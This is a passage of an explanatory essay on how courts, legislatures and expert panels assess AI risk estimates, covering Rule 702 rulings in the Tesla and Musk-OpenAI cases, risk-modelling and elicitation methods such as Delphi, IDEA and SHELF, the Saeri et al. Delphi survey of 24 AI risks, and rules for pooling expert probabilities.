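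The rule changed in December 2023 after more than 500 public comments, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. Few of the words are new, as Trial Magazine (2025) noted. The text now includes the "more likely than not" test because many judges had been leaving thin data or badly applied methods for the jury to weigh. The fourth requirement used to be that the expert had applied the methods reliably, and it is now that the opinion reflects a reliable application. This makes it easier for judges to exclude a conclusion that goes further than a sound method can support.

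Concern about such overstatement came partly from forensic science. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rules committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, wanted official guidance on forensic evidence. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to write the guidance, and the reporter said no.

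The same fault is easy to find in testimony about AI. Suppose novices with a chatbot complete 30% of the steps in a laboratory task and novices without one complete 20%. An expert can justifiably report an improvement of ten percentage points, but concluding that the chatbot "enables bioterrorism" goes well beyond the experiment, however carefully it was run.

An AI risk panel could apply the Daubert questions to every estimate it receives. For example, an expert might estimate a 20% chance that AI-assisted hackers will black out a major city within five years. Nobody can test this estimate soon, though the expert could add forecasts about smaller attacks in the next six months. The closest thing to an error rate is the expert's record on earlier forecasts, and many experts have none. A strict judge might exclude the estimate, but the panel's client has to decide how to protect the power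 grid anyway, so publishing the estimate with the answers to the four questions would be more useful than discarding it.

### What the judge admitted in the Tesla case

Both sides in the Tesla case asked Bloom to exclude the other's experts. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes, testified for the victims' side that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot locked him out for inattention 23 times. Each lockout lasted only for that drive, and McGee typically reset the system within minutes. Moore argued that a one-week lockout would probably have prevented the crash.

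Tesla objected that a longer lockout would have changed the timing of later lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom called this argument persuasive but admitted Moore's opinion, because expert testimony doesn't have to be certain, only reliable. She also noted that Moore's reasoning held whether McGee would have paid more attention to keep Autopilot or gone on misusing it and probably lost it.

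Moore's supporting evidence was much weaker. It included undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an "empirical study". Bloom agreed with Tesla that the conversations were hardly a study but accepted them as part of an engineer's experience. A panel should set a higher standard and ask for notes of who said what.

Bloom did exclude two of Moore's opinions. One was that releasing Autopilot as "beta" software was risky, which he said "speaks for itself". The other was that Tesla trained its customers too little. Bloom excluded that one because Moore didn't explain what training they lacked or how it would have helped. Bloom admitted much the same opinion from Cummings, an engineering professor, who had cited McGee's testimony, statements by Tesla's experts and the steps other carmakers had taken. He ruled differently because of the reasons the two experts gave. A panel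 can see such reasons only if it asks for them along with numbers.

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested three other companies' cars to show that no car of that year would have avoided the crash. Bloom admitted the night-time tests but excluded the daytime ones, in which the cars approached another vehicle from behind at 25 miles per hour. She found the daytime tests too unlike the crash, in which a car approached the side of a parked vehicle fast and at night. Tests of AI models raise the same question of how closely the conditions match the real danger.

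Tesla also complained that Moore and Cummings would repeat each other. Bloom replied that a quarterback and a physicist could both usefully explain how to throw a football, but she also cited the risk that jurors will go by the number of experts when several agree. Her comparison is a good argument for a panel with many disciplines, provided its members use different evidence.

### Extinction estimates in Musk's case against OpenAI

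In 2026, a California jury heard expert testimony about much larger risks. Elon Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a promise to run it as a nonprofit. His lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly 50 years, as an expert witness. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell, calling him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

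Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on four opinions from Russell in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She let him tell the jury that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks without more work on understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded the fourth, that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on statements by people whom the other side can't question. She also thought such unsupported numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury.

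Gonzalez Rogers was more lenient with an economist, Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk. Wazzan had no standard method. He combined Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own AI company, and his non-financial contributions. OpenAI said that Wazzan had cherry-picked these factors, but she left that for the jury to weigh. She cited decisions from before the 2023 amendment to support this, which suggests that the new wording has not stopped judges from leaving such problems to juries.

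The rulings are consistent in that Wazzan had worked out his number and could defend it, but nobody in the courtroom could defend the extinction probabilities. A panel can avoid this problem by asking members for their own estimates and reasons. It can also use a survey of other people's estimates as evidence of what those people believe, as long as it doesn't present the average as a member's finding.

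*Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the dangers Russell listed on the stand included lost jobs and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. The judge had found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks in general, but a panel could leave job losses to an economist and psychosis to a psychiatrist.

The testimony also had little to do with what the jury had to decide. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* pointed out that Russell did not show that OpenAI had broken any specific commitment. In May, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. That verdict does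 not show whether the jurors believed Russell.

### Hired experts and three ways to question them

Russell charged $5,000 an hour. That doesn't show the fee influenced the testimony, since Russell had been giving similar warnings for years. The bigger problem is how each side chooses its experts. Suppose 18 of 20 specialists think there is less than a 10% chance that a chatbot caused an injury, one says 40% and one says 90%. The claimant will hire the one who says 90%, and the company will hire someone who says 5%. A jury that hears only these two and splits the difference will arrive at 47.5%, several times what nearly all the specialists believe. A panel is likely to be distorted in the same way if companies and campaigners each nominate half its members.

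The traditional remedy is cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness. It is good at exposing gaps. Tesla's lawyers, for example, got Cummings to admit that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A panel could appoint one person to read each expert's past statements and ask the expert what would change their mind. The questioning should be done in writing or in private, so that debating skill matters less. The questioner should also ask how the expert used AI. In 2026, an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create a report backfired in a multimillion-dollar trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

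Federal judges can also appoint their own experts, though they rarely do. In 1996, facing thousands of claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, Judge Sam Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reviewed the research and reported two years later that it didn't support a link between the implants and those diseases. Both sides could question them. This is the closest thing in American courts to an AI risk panel, and it avoids the distortion that comes from each side hiring its own experts. But whoever appoints the experts has a great deal of influence, and AI can change a lot in the two years this panel took.

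Australian courts developed another method, concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". English judges have been able to order it since 2013. The experts usually meet beforehand without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't and why. They then give evidence side by side. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time, and they can answer and question each other before the lawyers question them.

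Suppose one biologist thinks a chatbot raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by 2 percentage points and another says 20. If they testify separately, they may never discover that the second was assuming access to a university laboratory. If they testify together, they could find this out within minutes and each give an estimate with and without the laboratory. The risk is that the more senior or confident biologist will win the other over. A panel that borrows the method should record everyone's estimates before discussion, since in Dalkey's experiments talking face to face made groups less accurate more often than it made them more accurate.

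### Legislative hearings

Legislators have no equivalent of the rule judges use to exclude unreliable experts. In the US Congress, the majority party's committee staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets to invite one or more. The record of a US House hearing on AI in the 2023–24 Congress lists a law professor, representatives of two software industry groups, and Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, who is labeled "Minority Witness". Committees often choose witnesses to support a position the committee already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most advisory committees to be balanced, but that requirement does not apply to hearings.

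Counts of AI witnesses by field and employer are scarce. Political scientists have coded the affiliations of congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018, but almost all hearings on general-purpose AI came later. Available reports suggest that industry was prominent early on. Executives from OpenAI, IBM, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face testified within a few months in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted just three researchers, ethicists or advocates at a Senate forum that September, which was not a formal hearing. One of the three was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so a count by employer would have put him with the companies.

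A count of witnesses should therefore record field and employer separately. Anyone could make one from the published witness lists, and it would show, for example, whether Congress has ever asked a labour economist about AI and jobs without an AI executive on the same panel.

Hearings and structured panels differ in other ways too:

| | Congressional hearing | Structured panel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often a few weeks to arrange | Typically three to four months for a three-round Delphi |
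| Publicity | Usually public, with named witnesses | Answers often anonymous, with a report afterwards |
| Questioning | Members ask what they like, usually for five minutes each | Every expert answers the same questions |
| Balance | Party staff choose the witnesses | Organisers can reserve places for each field |

The five-minute limit makes it hard to pursue a technical point. If 20 members question four witnesses, each witness gets about 25 minutes on average, and the members' own speeches use up part of that. Two witnesses may also never answer the same question, so a reader of the transcript can't tell whether they disagree.

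Hearings are better at getting facts from reluctant witnesses. Unlike a voluntary panel, a committee can subpoena a chief executive and question them under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Journalists and regulators can also check later whether an executive kept a public promise to test a model before release. To get a probability estimate, a committee would do better to commission written estimates from a panel first. It could then call the two panelists who disagree most and use its five-minute turns to ask each of them why.

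## Writing the questions and collecting the answers

The question "Is this AI dangerous?" is too vague, because one panel member may be thinking of hospital patients next year and another of human extinction this century. Nobody can answer it with a number that other experts could challenge or later events could refute. The organisers have to replace it with questions that everyone reads the same way, then collect the answers without letting the most confident member decide them.

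### From a worry to a question

Suppose Germany's health ministry fears that AI will help criminals attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The ministry could ask experts to assume that criminals can freely download an AI model that writes working malware by itself (the scenario). The experts would then estimate how many German hospitals with more than 200 beds (the population) will postpone planned operations (the event) for at least 24 hours (the threshold) because of ransomware during 2027 (the date).

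If the question doesn't set a threshold, one expert might count a hospital whose booking system failed for an hour. It also needs a scenario, because otherwise a low estimate could mean either that AI helps attackers very little or that criminals won't get hold of a good model. The organisers should also name the record that will settle the question, such as hospitals' reports to the federal cybersecurity agency. Gangs attacked hospitals long before AI could help them, so the panel should estimate the same number for a 2027 in which criminals don't have a good model, and the difference between the two estimates is the effect of AI.

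Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The format and the examples changed together, so either could be responsible. In another survey, asking when AI could do all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" moved the median date by 69 years.

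### Splitting a risk into parts

The yearly damage from AI-assisted ransomware depends on criminals, computer networks and money, and few people know much about all three. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore split such a risk into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

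With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly damage | $100 million | $360 million |

No factor grows by more than 60%, but the damage grows 3.6-fold. An expert who guessed the total directly could easily miss this. On a panel with several disciplines, a police analyst could estimate the number of attackers, a security specialist the probability of success, and an insurer or economist the damage. But Murray and colleagues had the same experts estimate every factor, because thinking about one often helps in estimating the others.

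The probability that an attack succeeds usually has to be split further. Suppose an attacker can enter a hospital's network with a fraudulent email (a 25% chance) or through a software flaw (20%). If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 40%. The attacker must then go undetected (50%) and lock both the files and the backups (25%), so the whole attack has a 5% chance of success (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25). Experts have to make each estimate assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Attackers who get into a network are probably more skilled than average, so an expert who estimates how often attackers in general could go undetected will give too low a figure.

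Splitting an attack into more steps makes each question easier and shows which step a defender should strengthen, but small errors multiply. If experts estimate the probability of each of ten steps 10% too low, the final probability will be about a third of what it should be (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A detailed model can also leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Murray and colleagues don't split a step further once an expert can estimate it, or when data already exist on how often the whole step succeeds. They also leave out steps that an attack doesn't strictly need.

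They also had to choose which attacks to model. Combining lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possibilities, most of them implausible or rare. The team ended up with nine scenarios, so their total covers only part of the risk from AI hacking. The method also assumes that the factors are independent, although more criminals would probably try an attack that had become more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for gradual harms such as job losses, which have no attacker and no clear sequence of steps. The dated indicators and scenarios that economists use are a better model for those harms.

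As in the 2025 malware study, the team tied each estimate to the hardest benchmark task that an AI model could solve. This meant the model succeeded more than nine times out of ten on that task and easier ones but usually failed on harder ones. The experts estimated each factor for criminals with full access to such a model. The organisers also gave them figures for the same attack without AI.

These baseline figures need checking too. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, then asked one cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three false figures. Other reviewers might not do as well, but any panel could easily run the same test.

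### Mistakes in the cyber study

The team applied this method in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set required 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, and the experts did this twice. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

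One expert seems to have ignored the baseline, giving an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure without it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability on one factor, although AI that can do harder tasks should generally help attackers more. Either answer could be deliberate. For example, AI might lead criminals to attack smaller firms, which would reduce the damage per attack. But with up to 200 numbers to fill in per round, carelessness is at least as likely. An online form could catch both problems by showing the baseline beside each answer, plotting the five answers as a line, and asking for a reason if the line is flat or falls below the baseline.

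The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters because the factors are multiplied together. If two experts differ by a factor of 10 on the number of attackers and a factor of 1.5 on the probability of success, their totals can differ by a factor of 15, and more discussion of the probability would do little to narrow that gap.

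Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree has some reason to be less certain. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts took little account of being outliers. This doesn't show that they were wrong, because an outlier may be the only one who knows the answer.

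### Overconfidence, anchoring and status

When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically does only about half the time. Experts aren't reliably better at this than novices. Experts' ranges tend to be closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects can cancel out.

One remedy is to ask the question in four steps. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. For the hospital question, an expert might answer 2, 10 and 4, with 60% confidence. To compare this with a colleague's range, the organisers can stretch it to a standard 80% by multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of 1.3 to 12. The method is rough, and if it produces a negative lower limit, the organisers should use zero.

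Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four steps on 79 experts in three studies. Epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and ecologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four steps appeared to work better than the usual method, in which the organisers fix the confidence level in advance. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to a large effect (0.04 to 1.18 standard deviations).

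Part of the benefit may come from asking for the two limits separately, which makes people search their memory twice. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite a 2004 experiment in which this slightly reduced overconfidence. They also tested a more elaborate method, asking people to spread probability over all the possible outcomes. They expected this to reduce overconfidence, but it usually increased it, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed.

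Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees or thinks of. Many organisers ask for the limits before the best guess so that the guess doesn't become an anchor, but the evidence for this order is weak. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tried both orders in three experiments with 550 people and found that the order rarely made a significant difference. In a more promising method, people repeatedly choose which of two values is closer to the truth instead of giving direct estimates, and a computer works out the range that fits their choices. In four experiments, *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compared this method with eight others and found that it led to much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses.

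Baseline figures anchor experts' estimates, but experts who never see them may be badly misinformed. A panel could measure the effect by showing half its members last year's figure and the other half a five-year average. If both figures are accurate but the two halves give very different estimates, the choice of baseline is influencing the estimates too much.

Status effects occur when people defer to a senior colleague, which can do harm because senior experts may not usually be right. *Expert Status and Performance* describes tests in which experts answered factual questions from their own fields. The experts largely agreed on which colleagues would do best, but these rankings poorly predicted who did. The usual remedies are to collect answers privately before anyone speaks and to hide who gave which answer. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review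 of published studies, describes weaker social pressure as one of Delphi's main strengths over other group methods.

### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and ordinary meetings

The nine cyber experts used the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. They first studied the material and answered alone. Superforecasters then led an online workshop where the experts discussed each other's estimates and reasons. The experts then answered alone again, and the organisers combined these second answers mathematically.

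The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to produce agreement. Like concurrent evidence in court, it can expose differing assumptions within minutes, whereas a written Delphi might need another round. Experts then answer a second time in private, so a junior expert can disagree with a famous one without announcing it.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed, also starts with private answers. Each expert gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles, and a facilitator plots the resulting curves for everyone to see. After discussing them, the group agrees on a single curve. This curve should describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if it doesn't match any expert's own view.

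| | First answers | Discussion | Final answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Spoken, if anyone gives them | Open | Whatever the group or its chair decides | Confident or senior members dominate |
| Delphi | Private | Written and anonymous | Private revisions | Slow; misunderstandings can survive |
| IDEA | Private | Open, with a facilitator | Private revisions, combined by formula | Status can still sway people |
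| SHELF | Private | Open, with a facilitator | One curve that the group agrees on | Relies on the facilitator; can hide dissent |

Ordinary meetings are useful for deciding what to ask but are a poor way to collect estimates. Delphi suits large panels, since hundreds of people can't hold one discussion. SHELF takes a lot of time per question, so it makes most sense for a few numbers that a decision depends on. IDEA is reasonable for a small panel with dozens of numbers to estimate, and it can also work remotely with more people. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

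IDEA still takes a lot of experts' time. One cyber scenario can require up to a month of part-time work, which is why Murray and colleagues also tried panels simulated by language models. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that such demands help explain why most elicitation in conservation remains informal.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

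Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public form and professional networks. Experts needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The response rate for the other two routes is unknown. Among participants who gave the information, 79% were based in North America or Europe and 4% worked at leading AI companies. An Australian bank funded the study and reviewed its design.

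The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, with summaries that a language model had helped write. They could then revise their own answers. The form contained their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. A total of 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

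| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
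| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, and the average probability that experts gave to catastrophic harm:

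| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

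Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more. The order of the top five means little because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and their intervals overlap.

Experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For these ratings, the team counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a minimum share were exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in the study's methods section but more than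 50% in its supplement, so an item with 55% on the median would meet only the supplement's threshold.

The team found much more consensus on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. The consensus rule may partly explain this. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, about half the answers must be 5 because nobody can answer higher, so the 50% requirement is almost automatic. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the answers are 3. But the 90% requirement is harder to meet at the end of the scale, where only two of the five possible answers count as close enough.

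### Problems with the severity scale

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit on the scale, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Suppose an expert sees a 15% chance of a loss between those figures and a 5% chance of a larger one. The expert could count the missing range as severe and report a 5% chance of catastrophe, or count it as catastrophic and report 20%. The first answer is below the study's 10% line and the second is above it. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after testing the questionnaire on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They acknowledge the gap, but decided that a sixth level would make the task harder without adding much precision. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

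The published scale also leaves unclear whether experts should add up losses over the five years. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. One year's loss of that size falls into the gap, but five years of such losses total $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on the scale. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, a medical formula that underestimates some patients' need for a kidney transplant may cause deaths, but the alternative might be an expensive test that those patients can't get.

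The scale treats very different harms as equal. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would equal at least $10 trillion, or 100 times the scale's catastrophic threshold for money. A 21% probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could mostly reflect expensive cybercrime, so it would be misleading to quote it as a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a global authoritarian "lock-in" might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that any single scale for 24 risks would be imprecise and that fixing this one would take a separate Delphi study. Asking about deaths and money separately would have been simpler, but it would have lengthened an already long questionnaire.

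Because experts rated only their own fields, a different group judged each risk. People often specialise in a risk because it worries them, so all the estimates may be too high, and comparisons between risks may partly reflect which experts worry most. Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists may be especially concerned and less well calibrated than proven forecasters, but reply that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also note that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a weak check, since anything from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%.

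One part of the study asked every expert to pick, from all 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity in its specialists' ratings. A future study could measure how much specialists differ from everyone else by asking a random sample of outsiders to rate each risk in full.

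Finally, nobody asked for the probability that *at least one* catastrophe would happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that probability would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same few events accounted for all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest probability given for any single risk. Many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures, but asking one more question would have given policymakers the number they are most likely to want.

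The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario has a similar weakness, because one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The team kept the description short because it feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people. That concern is fair for spending figures, but listing three or four specific policies would have made it much clearer what the experts thought would reduce the risk.

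Summaries can easily lose these details. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public page, says in its headline that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The headline should have begun with "Experts think", because a footnote in the full study describes the same figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

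### A vote share reported as a probability

Even when a question is carefully written, someone summarising the answers can misstate what they mean. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts. The organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. But according to the report, the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030.

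Bouchard pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 85% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it by mistake if it didn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 = 35%, which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule because the rule penalises squared errors. Under a rule that penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case.

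The institute's researchers defended the question. They wanted to be able to score the forecasts later, and anyone can count the panel's votes, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. They also trusted the panel's collective verdict more than any one expert's, and noted that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the other findings could still hold, but replied that few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

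By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The correction can't settle which question people thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate.

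titotal suggested asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which one the panel will most often choose, or what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The direct question records what experts believe, and the others give the organisers something to score. Organisers can also catch such problems before a survey starts by having a few testers think aloud as they answer, as Saeri and colleagues did with their six. A tester who says "I think there's a one in four chance of this" when the question is about votes has misread it, and there is still time to rewrite it.

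## Combining experts' answers

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company has to add a safeguard before releasing an AI model. Without the safeguard, criminals might use the model to cause $1 billion of damage within a year. The safeguard would prevent this and costs $50 million, so it is worth having if the probability of the damage is above 5% ($50 million / $1 billion). Five experts put that probability at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Whether the combined estimate is above 5% depends on how the regulator combines these five.

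### Four rules, two decisions

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, here 10.6%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability *p* into odds:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. The five experts' log odds are −6.91, −4.60, −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41, which average −3.60. That corresponds to odds of 0.027, or a probability of 2.7%.

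Extremizing multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, log odds of −3.60 become −5.40, a probability of 0.45%.

| Rule | Result | Require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6% | Yes |
| Median | 2% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | No |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 0.45% | No |

The mean depends mostly on one expert, whose answer of 40% contributes 8 of the 10.6 percentage points. The other four answers average only 3.3%. The median would be the same even if the two most worried experts had both said 99%. The geometric mean is most sensitive to answers near zero. If the least worried expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 2.7% to 1.1%, while the mean would have barely changed. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever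 the others said. An expert could therefore sway the result by overstating the risk if the panel uses the mean, or by understating it if the panel uses the geometric mean.

The choice of rule matters less when the threshold is 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for two experts, the mean and the geometric mean always fall on the same side of 50%. A court that asks two experts whether something is more likely than not would therefore get the same verdict with either rule. Thresholds for catastrophic risks are usually far lower, so the choice matters more there.

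### When each rule gives the right answer

Tammet and colleagues also worked out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the experts describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. Suppose one expert says 2% because she assumes the company will monitor its users, and another says 40% because he assumes criminals will run their own copy of the model. If the two situations are equally likely, the right answer is the average, 21%. If there is only a 10% chance that criminals get a copy, the right answer is a weighted average, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. The mean is also reasonable when the organisers have no idea which expert understands the problem best.

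It is badly wrong when the experts hold separate pieces of evidence about the same situation. Suppose attacks like this happen in 1% of cases, and two experts who know this each find a different warning sign that raises their estimate to 10%. Each sign has multiplied the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If the signs are independent (both when an attack is coming and when it isn't), they multiply the odds by 121 together. The result is 121:99, or 55%, although neither expert said more than 10%. In general, for two experts and a base rate of *b*:

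combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − *b*) / *b*

If both experts had read the same incident report, they would have only one warning sign between them, and the correct combined estimate would still be 10%.

The geometric mean suits experts who have pooled their evidence. It can also correct for overconfidence, and does so exactly when two experts have independent evidence, start from a base rate of 50%, and both state log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Most panels have some shared and some separate evidence. When Tammet and colleagues simulated two experts who each had one shared and one private observation, the best extremizing factor was 1.2, but no factor removed the error completely because the right correction differed from case to case.

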